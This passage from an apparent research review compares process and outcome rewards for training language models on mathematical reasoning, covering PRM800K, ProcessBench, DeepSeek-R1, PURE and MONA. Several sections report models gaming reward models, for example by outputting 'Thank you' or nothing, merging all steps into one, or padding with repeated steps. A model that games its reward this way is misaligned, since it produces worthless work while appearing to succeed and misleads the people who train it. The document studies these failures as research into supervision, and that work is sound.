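The PRM could identify correct solutions even when they were very rare. GPT-4 simplified $\tan 100^\circ + 4\sin 100^\circ$ correctly in about one attempt in 1,000, and the PRM ranked a correct solution first. It also missed subtle mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The PRM accepted a solution in which GPT-4 counted five outcomes, out of 30, that leave the bags with the same contents. There are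 ten, because Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour that Alice gave him and he can return either.

The ORM and PRM had been trained on different solutions, so the difference in labels might not explain the gap. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large PRM marked the mistakes. They trained one set of models on where the PRM found the first mistake, another only on whether it found any mistake, and the last only on whether the final answer was correct.

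Reward models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size, from one to 200 solutions per problem. Labels for whether the working contained a mistake also helped noticeably more than labels for whether the answer was correct. Step labels therefore seem to help both by locating the mistake and by not giving credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning. However, the large PRM had learned from human step labels, so even its labels for whole solutions reflected some of what it had learned from them.

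### Results on new exams and harder problems

The researchers also tested the methods on science exams and mathematics competitions newer than GPT-4's original training data. With 100 samples per question, the PRM picked a correct answer on 72.9 per cent of 234 questions, the ORM on 63.8 per cent and majority voting on 61.3 per cent. The ORM beat majority voting overall only because of the competition questions, and did worse in calculus, chemistry and physics. The PRM did best in all four groups, though some groups had as few as 45 questions.

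If process supervision reduced capability more on harder tasks, the PRM's lead should have shrunk on the hardest problems. Lightman and colleagues divided the test problems into fifths by how often GPT-4 solved them, and the PRM did better than the ORM in every fifth. On the easiest fifth, the ORM got slightly worse with more samples, since each extra sample gave a wrong solution another chance to get a high score, while the PRM held steady. But people could still check the steps in the hardest fifth, even though the problems were hard for GPT-4 to solve, so the result doesn't address Byrnes's worry about work that supervisors can't judge.

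### The claim of a negative tax

The two studies seem to disagree, since step labels barely improved final answers in one but clearly improved them in the other. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of step supervision. In their small experiments, a reward model trained on a few step labels did about as well as one trained on many answer labels, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. With more step labels, the PRM did better. The PRM may also have had less to add on GSM8K because the ORM was already good at checking steps there.

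Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it improves performance, but said nobody knew how far this would hold outside mathematics. The evidence is good for choosing among solutions to these math problems. The claim covers only performance and leaves out the cost of the step labels.

A more important limit is that the researchers never used reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. Long training against the PRM might have taught that model to write steps that the PRM overrates, like the count of coloured balls.

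### Labelling steps by sampling

The expense of PRM800K led researchers to look for ways to label steps without human annotators. *Verify and Reinforce LLMs Step-by-step without Human Annotations* (2023) introduced Math-Shepherd, which has a model finish the solution several times from each step. The step's label depends on how often those completions reach the right answer. Like training an ORM, this requires people to supply only the correct answer to each problem. With eight completions per step, labelling a ten-step solution takes 80 completions.

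Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, independently developed nearly the same method and compared it with an ORM. Their PRM improved on the ORM's accuracy by 0.67 percentage points on GSM8K, 4.16 points on MATH and 0.92 points on a set of beginner programming tasks. On MATH it was still less accurate than majority voting. The researchers think this may be because their reward model was smaller than the model whose solutions it judged.

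Even these gains depended on how Wang and colleagues combined the step scores. When they multiplied the scores, as Lightman and colleagues had done, the PRM did worse than the ORM. It did best when they used the highest score of any step. This is because each automatic label is an estimate of the solution's chance of success after that step. Suppose a correct three-step solution has a 0.3 chance of success after the first step, 0.6 after the second and 0.9 after the third. The product is 0.16, although every step is correct and the solution is very likely to be right.

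The underlying problem, according to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), is that a model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one, so its success or failure doesn't establish whether the step was correct. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team, got the best results by counting a step as correct if any of eight completions succeeded.

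That rule becomes unreliable on hard problems. If a model succeeds 90 per cent of the time after a correct step, its eight completions will almost never all fail. If it succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, they all fail with probability $0.9^8$, or 43 per cent, and the correct step gets the label "wrong". A flawed step from which the model recovers 10 per cent of the time gets the label "correct" in 57 per cent of cases, as often as the correct step does, so the label hardly depends on whether the step is sound.

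### Finding the first mistake

Measuring this damage required solutions whose mistakes people had already located. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions by 12 openly available models, on problems from grade school to olympiad level. The task is to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. If $a_e$ is the accuracy on solutions with a mistake and $a_c$ the accuracy on solutions without one, the score is

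$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}.$$

This formula gives a low score to a checker that approves everything. On the hardest problems, one PRM accepted 95 per cent of the sound solutions but located only 4 per cent of the mistakes, and scored 7.7.

The collection also shows how often a solution with a right answer contains a wrong step. The table gives these rates alongside the scores of three checkers. The two PRMs started from the same model with 7 billion parameters but were trained on different labels. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, had no special training for the task and was only prompted to find the mistake.

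| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with a wrong step | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |
| Score of PRM with Math-Shepherd labels | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Score of PRM with PRM800K labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Score of o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

More than half of the correct answers to Omni-MATH's olympiad-level problems came with faulty working, compared with one in 29 on GSM8K. Checking only the final answer would count all of these solutions as correct. This difference may be another reason why step labels helped more on MATH than on GSM8K, and it suggests that outcome supervision is a less reliable guide to sound reasoning on harder problems.

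Human supervision also gets harder. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics, yet they hesitated so much on olympiad problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions. Among solutions found to contain a mistake, the first three annotators all agreed on where it was 67 per cent of the time on GSM8K and 48 per cent on Omni-MATH. The researchers added up to two more annotators where necessary, and discarded about 30 per cent of all solutions because no three annotators agreed. These are early signs of the difficulty that Byrnes predicts, though better tools or more time might have reduced it.

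### Good selectors and good checkers

Zhang and colleagues used ProcessBench to compare three sources of step labels, and the ranking of the sources depended on the test. Best-of-8 accuracy is averaged over seven sets of problems.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judgements by a language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
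| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRM that was worst at finding mistakes was the best at picking answers, by a point, but none of the PRMs beat majority voting, which got 66.2 per cent. Best-of-N evaluation checks only the final answer, so approving faulty reasoning that reaches a correct answer doesn't lower a PRM's result, while rejecting it can. Researchers who tune a PRM for best-of-N therefore risk turning it into an ORM, which judges only the answer. Several public PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40 per cent of solutions.

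To get cleaner labels, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which sampled completions and a language model's judgement agreed on where the first mistake was, which removed about 60 per cent of the data. A PRM trained on the remainder found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the language model's judgements.

They then used the same filter on a larger dataset to train a 72-billion-parameter PRM and compared it with an ORM of the same size that their team had released earlier. The PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and the ORM 38.9. In best-of-8, the PRM scored 69.3 per cent and the ORM 68.9, and the ORM was ahead on four of the seven sets. The two models had different training data, so this isn't a controlled test. It is still a useful check on the claim of a negative tax, because the PRM was much better at judging steps but barely better at picking answers. Lightman and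 colleagues had found a larger gap in picking answers, but with many more samples to choose from.

### Step checkers trained on answers alone

Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that an ORM could learn to check steps without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this effect. The checker is a language model that reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and then judges whether the answer is right. The reward depends only on that final judgement, so training reinforces everything the model wrote before a correct judgement, including any inaccurate step labels.

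For example, one solution states that zero raised to a very large positive power is 1, citing the rule that any positive number to the power zero is 1. A checker that detects the reversed rule will mark the answer wrong and earn the reward. Without reading the steps closely, it would have to guess.

Training on 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. It scored 89.5 on GSM8K and 80.0 on the harder Omni-MATH, a much smaller drop than the earlier PRMs showed. The 72-billion-parameter PRM had scored 78.3 overall, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were only prompted to check the steps, scored about 79. Only o1-mini did better, with 87.9. The comparison leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, so the best possible score today may well be higher.

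*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), from the same month, reports results that favor step labels more. In its ProcessBench comparison, the PRM that Zhang and colleagues released, which was trained on a large set of step labels, still had the best overall score. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels, which stand in for real step labels, scored very low.

Several results suggest that the reasoning matters in Fan and colleagues' method. Training improved a model's step checking by 13.9 points when it reasoned before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it gave them without reasoning first. Training the same model to solve problems, with a reward for correct answers, didn't improve its step checking. Two annotators with doctoral-level training also examined the checker's work on 60 solutions. It handled the first mistake correctly in 47 of them, and in 38 of those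 it also explained the mistake correctly.

Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on ProcessBench, which tests step checking, by 25 points, but hardly improved its selection of answers. In best-of-8, the model chose a correct solution 72.8 per cent of the time before training and 73.3 per cent after. Majority voting was correct 67.8 per cent of the time.

### When answers stop teaching about steps

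Fan and colleagues also derived a condition under which a checker has to learn something about steps. Let $D$ be whether the answer is correct, $Y$ the correctness of the steps, $R$ what the model has picked up before it starts reasoning, and $Z$ the reasoning it writes. Then

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning adds about the steps. The right side is the uncertainty about the answer before the model reasons, minus two terms. The first term grows with the checker's error rate $P_e$, for error rates up to one half. The second is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the correctness of every step were known.

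The figures from ProcessBench show how this guarantee weakens. Half of the answers in each set were correct before annotation. On GSM8K, knowing whether a solution contains a mistake leaves about 0.11 bits of uncertainty about whether its answer is correct. On Omni-MATH it leaves about 0.70, because so many solutions with mistakes still reach the correct answer. If a checker started with no information about the answer but always judged it correctly after reasoning, its reasoning would have to carry at least 0.89 bits about the steps on GSM8K but only 0.30 on Omni-MATH. These are minimums, and the score of 80.0 on Omni-MATH suggests that a checker can learn much more about the steps than that.

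During training, one weaker model kept getting better at judging answers, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues think it had found a shortcut for predicting whether a solution was wrong without locating the error. A version first trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained largely on verifiable rewards, improved on both measures and then levelled off.

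This reward also creates a safety problem, because it does not train a checker to penalize a step that gets a good result in a way people would reject. People who label steps can mark such a step as bad.

The method helped less with agents that search the web or use other programs. On a test of finding the first bad action, three models' average accuracy rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, but none reached 50 per cent. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent often fails because it gathered too little evidence or never took a necessary action. In those cases, the record may contain no clearly wrong step.

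## Training experiments with step rewards

Most of those comparisons used PRMs only to choose among finished solutions. Training the solver against a PRM is a harder test, because each update makes high-scoring steps more common, including any the PRM overrated. In mathematics, a program can check whether the answers improve as the scores rise.

### A reasoning model trained on answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, one of the best-known reasoning models, without rewarding any steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company started from a 671-billion-parameter language model and applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic problems. One part of the reward was for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests. The other part, weighted equally, was for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections. The content of the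 reasoning did not affect the reward.

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples 16 answers to each question and compares them with one another. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, every token in that answer gets the same credit:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, each token in a correct answer gets +1.73 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

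R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American secondary-school competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps. Majority voting raised it to 86.7 per cent. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 per cent. The model's reasoning got longer throughout training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, although DeepSeek had not rewarded the model for checking its work. The training used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, not counting the original language model.

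DeepSeek had left the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning may limit what a model explores. Solutions written by people often leave out reflection and checking, and a model that copies them can't easily find better methods. If the hypothesis is right, step rewards based on human judgement could hold a model back in the way Byrnes illustrates with Move 37.

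DeepSeek's next model, R1, offers a rough test of the hypothesis. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, so DeepSeek first trained the same base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style, and then used reinforcement learning. Later stages added more examples and another round of reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | R1-Zero | R1 after its first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
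|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 75.8 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

R1-Zero, whose reasoning was freer, still scored higher than the final R1 on the olympiad and the science questions, as the hypothesis predicts, but far lower on programming. R1-Zero also used 101,000 chip-hours to R1's 41,000, and late in its training it could write up to 65,536 tokens per answer, twice the limit in R1's first round. Either difference could explain its higher olympiad score.

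### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

DeepSeek also tried PRMs and lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. It found that in general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be too unreliable, and human labels don't scale. DeepSeek also thought that a PRM would inevitably lead to reward hacking, and that retraining the PRM would take more computing and complicate the process. It agreed that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but judged that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning didn't justify the overhead.

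These are reasonable objections from people who had tried the method at scale. But DeepSeek published no training run that differed from R1-Zero's only in using a PRM, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the PRM raised or lowered accuracy. R1-Zero is good evidence that outcome rewards are enough to produce strong mathematical reasoning, but DeepSeek itself warns that its failures with PRMs don't show that they can't work.

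DeepSeek's published example of reward hacking comes from a reward model that scored how helpful the final response was, so it doesn't involve a PRM either. As training raised that score, performance on competitive programming problems fell. DeepSeek then limited such rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in R1's second round of reinforcement learning. For reasoning problems, it avoided learned reward models, whether they judged answers or reasoning steps. Its experience may therefore be better evidence about learned reward models than about step rewards, since a program can sometimes check steps too.

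### A reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek did measure the cost of one reward on the content of reasoning. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought, so for R1 the company added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

A chain of thought with 150 English words out of 200 earns a reward of 0.75 if the target language is English. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is correct, so any effect on accuracy comes from restricting how the model writes.

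To measure that effect, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the reward. The model trained with the reward kept to one language, while the other mixed languages more and more as training went on. Accuracy on mathematics was about the same, and accuracy on programming was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted this small loss because people found the reasoning easier to read. The experiment tested only a mild restriction on a fairly small model.

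The GRPO formula suggests that such a language reward could do more damage on questions the model never solves. Suppose all 16 answers to a hard question are wrong, and eight have a language score of 1.00 and eight a score of 0.98. The formula divides by the spread of the rewards, so the first eight get +1 and the others −1, the same values that correct and wrong answers get when half the group is correct. All of the model's training on that question would then come from the language reward.

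### Why adding up step scores encourages padding

A more basic problem with PRMs is that reinforcement learning adds up the scores they give to each step, so padding a solution with unnecessary steps can raise its total. The table shows three solutions whose steps a PRM has scored from 0 to 1.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound steps | 0.9 each | 2.7 | 0.9 |
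| The same, after restating the problem five times | 0.9 for three, 0.8 for five | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| Nine tidy steps and a fatal mistake | 0.8 for nine, 0.1 for one | 7.3 | 0.1 |

Training on the sum of the step rewards favours the solution with the fatal mistake, even though the PRM detected it. Training on the minimum favours the solution with three sound steps, and adding steps cannot raise the score.

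Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that summing is the main reason why PRMs fail in training. They point out that researchers who use a PRM to choose among solutions typically rank each solution by its lowest step score, then switch to the sum when they train. Their own method, PURE, gives every step up to the worst one the worst step's score, because those steps led to it. Later steps get nothing. In practice they use a smooth version, which replaces each score $r_i$ with

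$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and then adds up the results as usual. The fraction gives low scores more weight, and a smaller $T$ makes the sum closer to the minimum. With the value of 0.1 that they used in training, a score of 0.2 next to two scores of 0.9 gets 99.8 per cent of the weight.

One of their examples is a nine-step attempt whose first three steps only plan the solution. Their PRM can give negative scores. The last two columns show the credit each step gets under the two methods, with $T$ set to 1. Positive credit makes a step more likely in future.

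| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With the sum, the planning steps become much more likely. Every step that attempts to solve the problem becomes less likely, including the two that the PRM scored well, so the model learns to plan and then stop. With the smooth minimum, every step becomes a little less likely, and the probability of the first mistake falls the most.

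### What the minimum doesn't fix

Cheng and colleagues trained three models from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 8,000 problems from MATH. Their process reward model (PRM), which scores each reasoning step, was trained on OpenAI's PRM800K labels. When they used the sum of the step scores as the reward, training collapsed at training step 25. The average score on five sets of competition problems fell from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent by training step 80. When they used the lowest step score instead, training stayed stable for more than 200 training steps.

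The next table gives average accuracy on those five sets. "Both" means training with the PRM plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems, while training on answers alone used checks on all of them.

| Starting model | Before training | Answers only | PRM only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |

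The researchers report an average of 49.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with the PRM only, but the five scores they list average 48.3, the same as for training on answers only. On this evidence, a PRM can replace answer checks without an obvious loss of accuracy. On MATH problems, the runs with a PRM matched the accuracy of training on answers in about 30 per cent as many training steps.

Combining the two rewards looks even better, but the largest gain, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, comes almost entirely from one set of 40 problems. The combination solved 33 of them, while each of the other methods solved 24. Without that set, the model averages 46.0 with the combination, 45.4 with the PRM alone and 45.3 with answer rewards alone. The other two models still gain about 3.4 points over answer rewards alone when that set is left out, so the improvement probably isn't just luck.

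Cheng and colleagues found that training on the PRM alone eventually became unstable. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the PRM's scores rose sharply at around step 270 while the share of correct answers collapsed. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. This kind of reward hacking appeared in every run that used only the PRM. A PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening remark can get a high score even if no solution follows. Taking the lowest step score probably makes this worse, since a one-step response has only one chance of a low score.

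They found another kind when they compared each step's reward with the average step reward in other solutions. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step solution loses 1.0 in total, while a one-step solution loses only 0.1. The model began to write everything as one long step, which left the PRM with no separate steps to judge. Changing the comparison fixed this.

Answer checks on 800 problems were enough to prevent the empty responses, but a program that checks answers can also reward bad text. In a run that combined answer checks with doubled PRM rewards, a few long, repetitive solutions happened to end in the right answer, so the checker accepted them. Within five updates, the model was repeating itself so much that training collapsed. A filter that gave such solutions no reward didn't help much, because the model began repeating itself in ways the filter didn't detect.

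*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) repeated the PURE set-up with three runs for each combination of model and reward. Where reward hacking occurred, it reports results from the last version of the model saved before the hacking began. Cheng and colleagues likewise report the best saved version from each run. This is a fair way to find out what a PRM can teach, but it doesn't show what is lost when training fails. Detecting when a model has started to hack its PRM also requires known answers, so developers who used step rewards because they couldn't check results wouldn't have that warning.

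### Rewarding progress and splitting up the outcome

Step rewards can also supplement an outcome reward, with the final answer still counting most. Setlur and colleagues at Google tested their advantage-based rewards this way on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. As a baseline, they trained the same models on the outcome reward alone. They note that earlier training with automatically labelled process reward models had improved accuracy by only 1 to 2 per cent over outcome reward models.

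Their step rewards did much better. Training with them improved the smaller starting model by 11 per cent and the larger by 15 per cent, in both cases over 7 per cent more than training on outcomes alone. It also matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in about a sixth of the iterations, though this saving doesn't account for the solutions that the researchers sampled beforehand to train the reward model.

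The added step rewards seem to work by keeping the model's attempts varied. After training on outcomes alone, the smaller model was less likely than an earlier version to find a correct solution when given 64 or more attempts per problem. With step rewards, it was more likely than the earlier version to do so at every number of attempts up to 128. When combined with a search over possible steps, the model trained with step rewards also solved problems in 16 or 32 attempts that the earlier version had failed to solve in 256.

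In a toy experiment, a small network had to produce a hidden sequence of five symbols and got an outcome reward only for the whole sequence. Adding exact step rewards cut the number of samples it needed by a factor of ten, but only when the policy used to measure progress was of intermediate strength, as the theory predicts. The form of the step reward also mattered. When researchers trained a language model with step rewards based on a strong model's chance of success after each step, instead of the change in that chance, the language model learned only to rephrase the question.

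These are matched comparisons of accuracy, because the models started from the same point and differed only in the added reward. But the step rewards measure progress towards a correct answer, not whether a person would accept the step. The experiment therefore shows that more frequent rewards can improve accuracy, but not that humans can supervise reasoning without reducing capability.

PRIME (2025) also creates step rewards without step labels. It builds on an idea from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), in which the reward model is itself a language model. Its score for a whole solution $y$ is

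$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the probability that the reward model gives the text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The developers train $r(y)$ to predict whether the answer is correct. Because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the total splits into a reward for each token $y_t$. With $\beta$ at 1, a token that the reward model finds twice as likely as the reference model does earns $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and one that it finds half as likely loses the same amount.

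According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME keeps updating this reward model during training, using only whether each new answer is correct, and adds the model's step rewards to the outcome reward. This avoids the expense of relabelling steps whenever the policy changes, which was one of DeepSeek's objections to PRMs. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, a PRIME model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.9 per cent, while two models trained from the same base on answers alone averaged 48.0 and 48.3. The training recipes differed, so a gap of less than one point is not evidence of a gain, but there is also no sign of a large loss.

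### Checking steps with a program

In some tasks, a program can check the steps as well as the answer. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such checks in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* to reward reasoning without a learned judge. They first trained models to write in a fixed format, so that simple rules could find each claim. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the final answer and the accuracy of the claims, with more weight on the kinds of claim the model still got wrong.

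The main task was choosing the best move in chess puzzles. A model might write that a move captures a pawn, that play will continue in a certain way, and that the player moving has an 87 per cent chance of winning. A program checked each claim against the rules of chess or against Stockfish, a very strong chess engine. A win estimate got full credit if it was within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's, about half if it was five points off, and none if it was ten points off. The researchers used the same method on school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, where the program checked each calculation and whether the final answer agreed with the reasoning.

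The table compares models trained from the same starting version with or without the rewards for claims. Accuracy is the share of correct answers or best moves. Consistency is the share of cases in which the final choice follows from the model's own reasoning. In chess, this means the model chooses the move it gave the highest chance of winning.

| Task and model | Accuracy, outcome only | Accuracy, with step checks | Consistency, outcome only | Consistency, with step checks |
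|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | 76.0% | 76.3% | 62.1% | 88.9% |
| Chess, Qwen3-1.7B | 51.4% | 52.2% | 0.1% | 97.9% |
| Chess, Qwen3-4B | 54.6% | 54.4% | 0.0% | 96.8% |
| Chess, Qwen3-8B | 53.4% | 53.6% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54.1% | 54.5% | 31.2% | 98.5% |

Accuracy hardly changed in any of the five comparisons, but the reasoning improved a great deal. On GSM8K, the share of correct calculations rose from 65.8 to 90.5 per cent. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had also found large differences in reasoning despite similar final-answer errors.

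Some of the lowest consistency figures make the outcome-trained models' reasoning look worse than it was, because the researchers gave the worst possible score to a model that left out its reasoning or wrote it in an unusable form, and the step rewards taught models to fill in the format that the test required. But other evidence also suggests that the outcome-trained models reasoned worse. Three language models compared the reasoning of both 8-billion-parameter models, at equal accuracy, with that of versions trained on outcomes without the fixed format. They rated the step-checked reasoning 3.4 and 3.3 out of 5 overall, compared with 2.6 and 2.3 for the outcome-trained versions.

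The researchers also tested whether the reasoning affected the answer. When they changed which move had the highest win estimate, the step-checked model changed its final move in 93.6 per cent of positions, compared with 41.5 per cent for the outcome-trained model.

The step checks lengthened each training step for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by about 3 per cent, from about 610 seconds to 630. That figure leaves out the time spent running Stockfish on all the positions in advance. Using GPT-4o-mini to score the reasoning instead made training about 25 per cent longer and produced reasoning that two other models rated worse. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini rewarded a self-questioning style instead of correct claims.

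This is the best-matched evidence that step rewards need not lower accuracy, but it is an easy case for process supervision because the supervisor was far better at the task than the models. Stockfish plays chess better than any person and could rate a good move highly even if it looked odd.

### A ten-point gain in a small model

The largest reported gain comes from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained it on GSM8K for 580 training steps on one A100 chip, changing only the mix of rewards. Their step reward was the share of the model's reasoning steps that matched calculations in GSM8K's worked solutions, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

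| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.3% |
| 50% steps, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| Steps only | 63.7% |

Rewarding only steps beat rewarding only outcomes by ten percentage points, or about 130 of the 1,319 test problems. But the step reward drew on worked solutions, while the outcome reward used only final answers, so part of the gain may come from the extra information. Adding a small amount of step reward lowered accuracy by more than four points, while adding more raised it. Palandye and colleagues think the two rewards conflicted at that lower setting. But they ran each version only once, so the drop could instead reflect variation of several points between runs, which would make the ten-point gap less certain too.

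The reasoning got worse by most of the paper's measures, contrary to its abstract. On 45 test problems, GPT-4o rated the reasoning valid in 22 per cent of cases after training on steps alone and in 40 per cent after training on outcomes. The best result, 60 per cent, came from the mixture with 90 per cent step reward. Solutions differed from the reference length by an average of 6.5 steps after training on steps alone and 3.6 after training on outcomes.

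Padding could explain some of this. A solution with three matching steps and one wrong step scores 0.75. If the program counts repeated steps as matches, repeating two of the matching steps raises the score to five out of six, or 0.83. When the reference solution has four steps, a six-step solution is just short enough to avoid the penalty. The researchers saw the model duplicate steps. It learned to get more answers right, but its written reasoning became a worse guide to how a person should solve the problem.

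### Larger models and longer training

None of these experiments found a clear loss of accuracy from well-designed step rewards, but the gains vary from nothing to ten points. Much of the variation may depend on how accurate outcome training has already made the model. On GSM8K, outcome rewards brought Qwen3-0.6B to 76 per cent, and Kim and colleagues' step checks added almost nothing. Outcome rewards left Palandye and colleagues' model at 54 per cent, with more room to improve. The models, the step rewards and the amount of training all differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

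Within the studies, the gains don't shrink steadily as models grow. Setlur and colleagues found a gain of more than 7 per cent at both 2 and 9 billion parameters. In chess, the changes were +0.8, −0.2 and +0.2 points for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which looks like noise around zero. But R1-Zero has about 75 times as many parameters as the largest of these models, so the trend could easily differ at that scale.

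The bigger uncertainty is how step rewards would perform in longer training. They mainly make models learn faster, so a model trained on outcomes may catch up with more training. Step rewards would still save computing in that case, but the final difference in accuracy could be small. Longer training also gives a model more opportunity to exploit flaws in a process reward model (PRM). Cheng and colleagues sampled about 256,000 solutions in a full run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and when the PRM was the only source of reward, reward hacking began about halfway through. DeepSeek sampled about 5.3 million solutions for R1-Zero, so a PRM used in a run of that size would have to resist hacking over about 20 times as many samples.

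A program that checks steps might be harder to exploit, because it doesn't score "Thank you" as good mathematics. But Kim and colleagues trained for only 300 steps, and a checker that covers only some claims leaves the rest of the reasoning unsupervised. To measure any loss of capability at the scale developers care about, someone would have to repeat a run like R1-Zero's with step rewards added, use the same total computing (including what it takes to make the step labels), and continue until neither version was improving.

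## Experiments that reward actions before their results are known

In most of those experiments, an early step could still earn credit for what followed it. One-step approval removes that credit, and Byrnes predicts that very advanced systems trained this way might do nothing significant. The main experimental test of one-step approval is MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried on two language-model tasks and a small simulated world. One of the researchers confirmed to Byrnes that MONA was the method he had written about.

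### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the system to choose the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\right],$$

where $T$ is the last step. MONA trains it to maximise only

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r^I_i + r^A_i\right].$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward, which is often zero until the task is finished, and $r^A_i$ is the supervisor's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be later.

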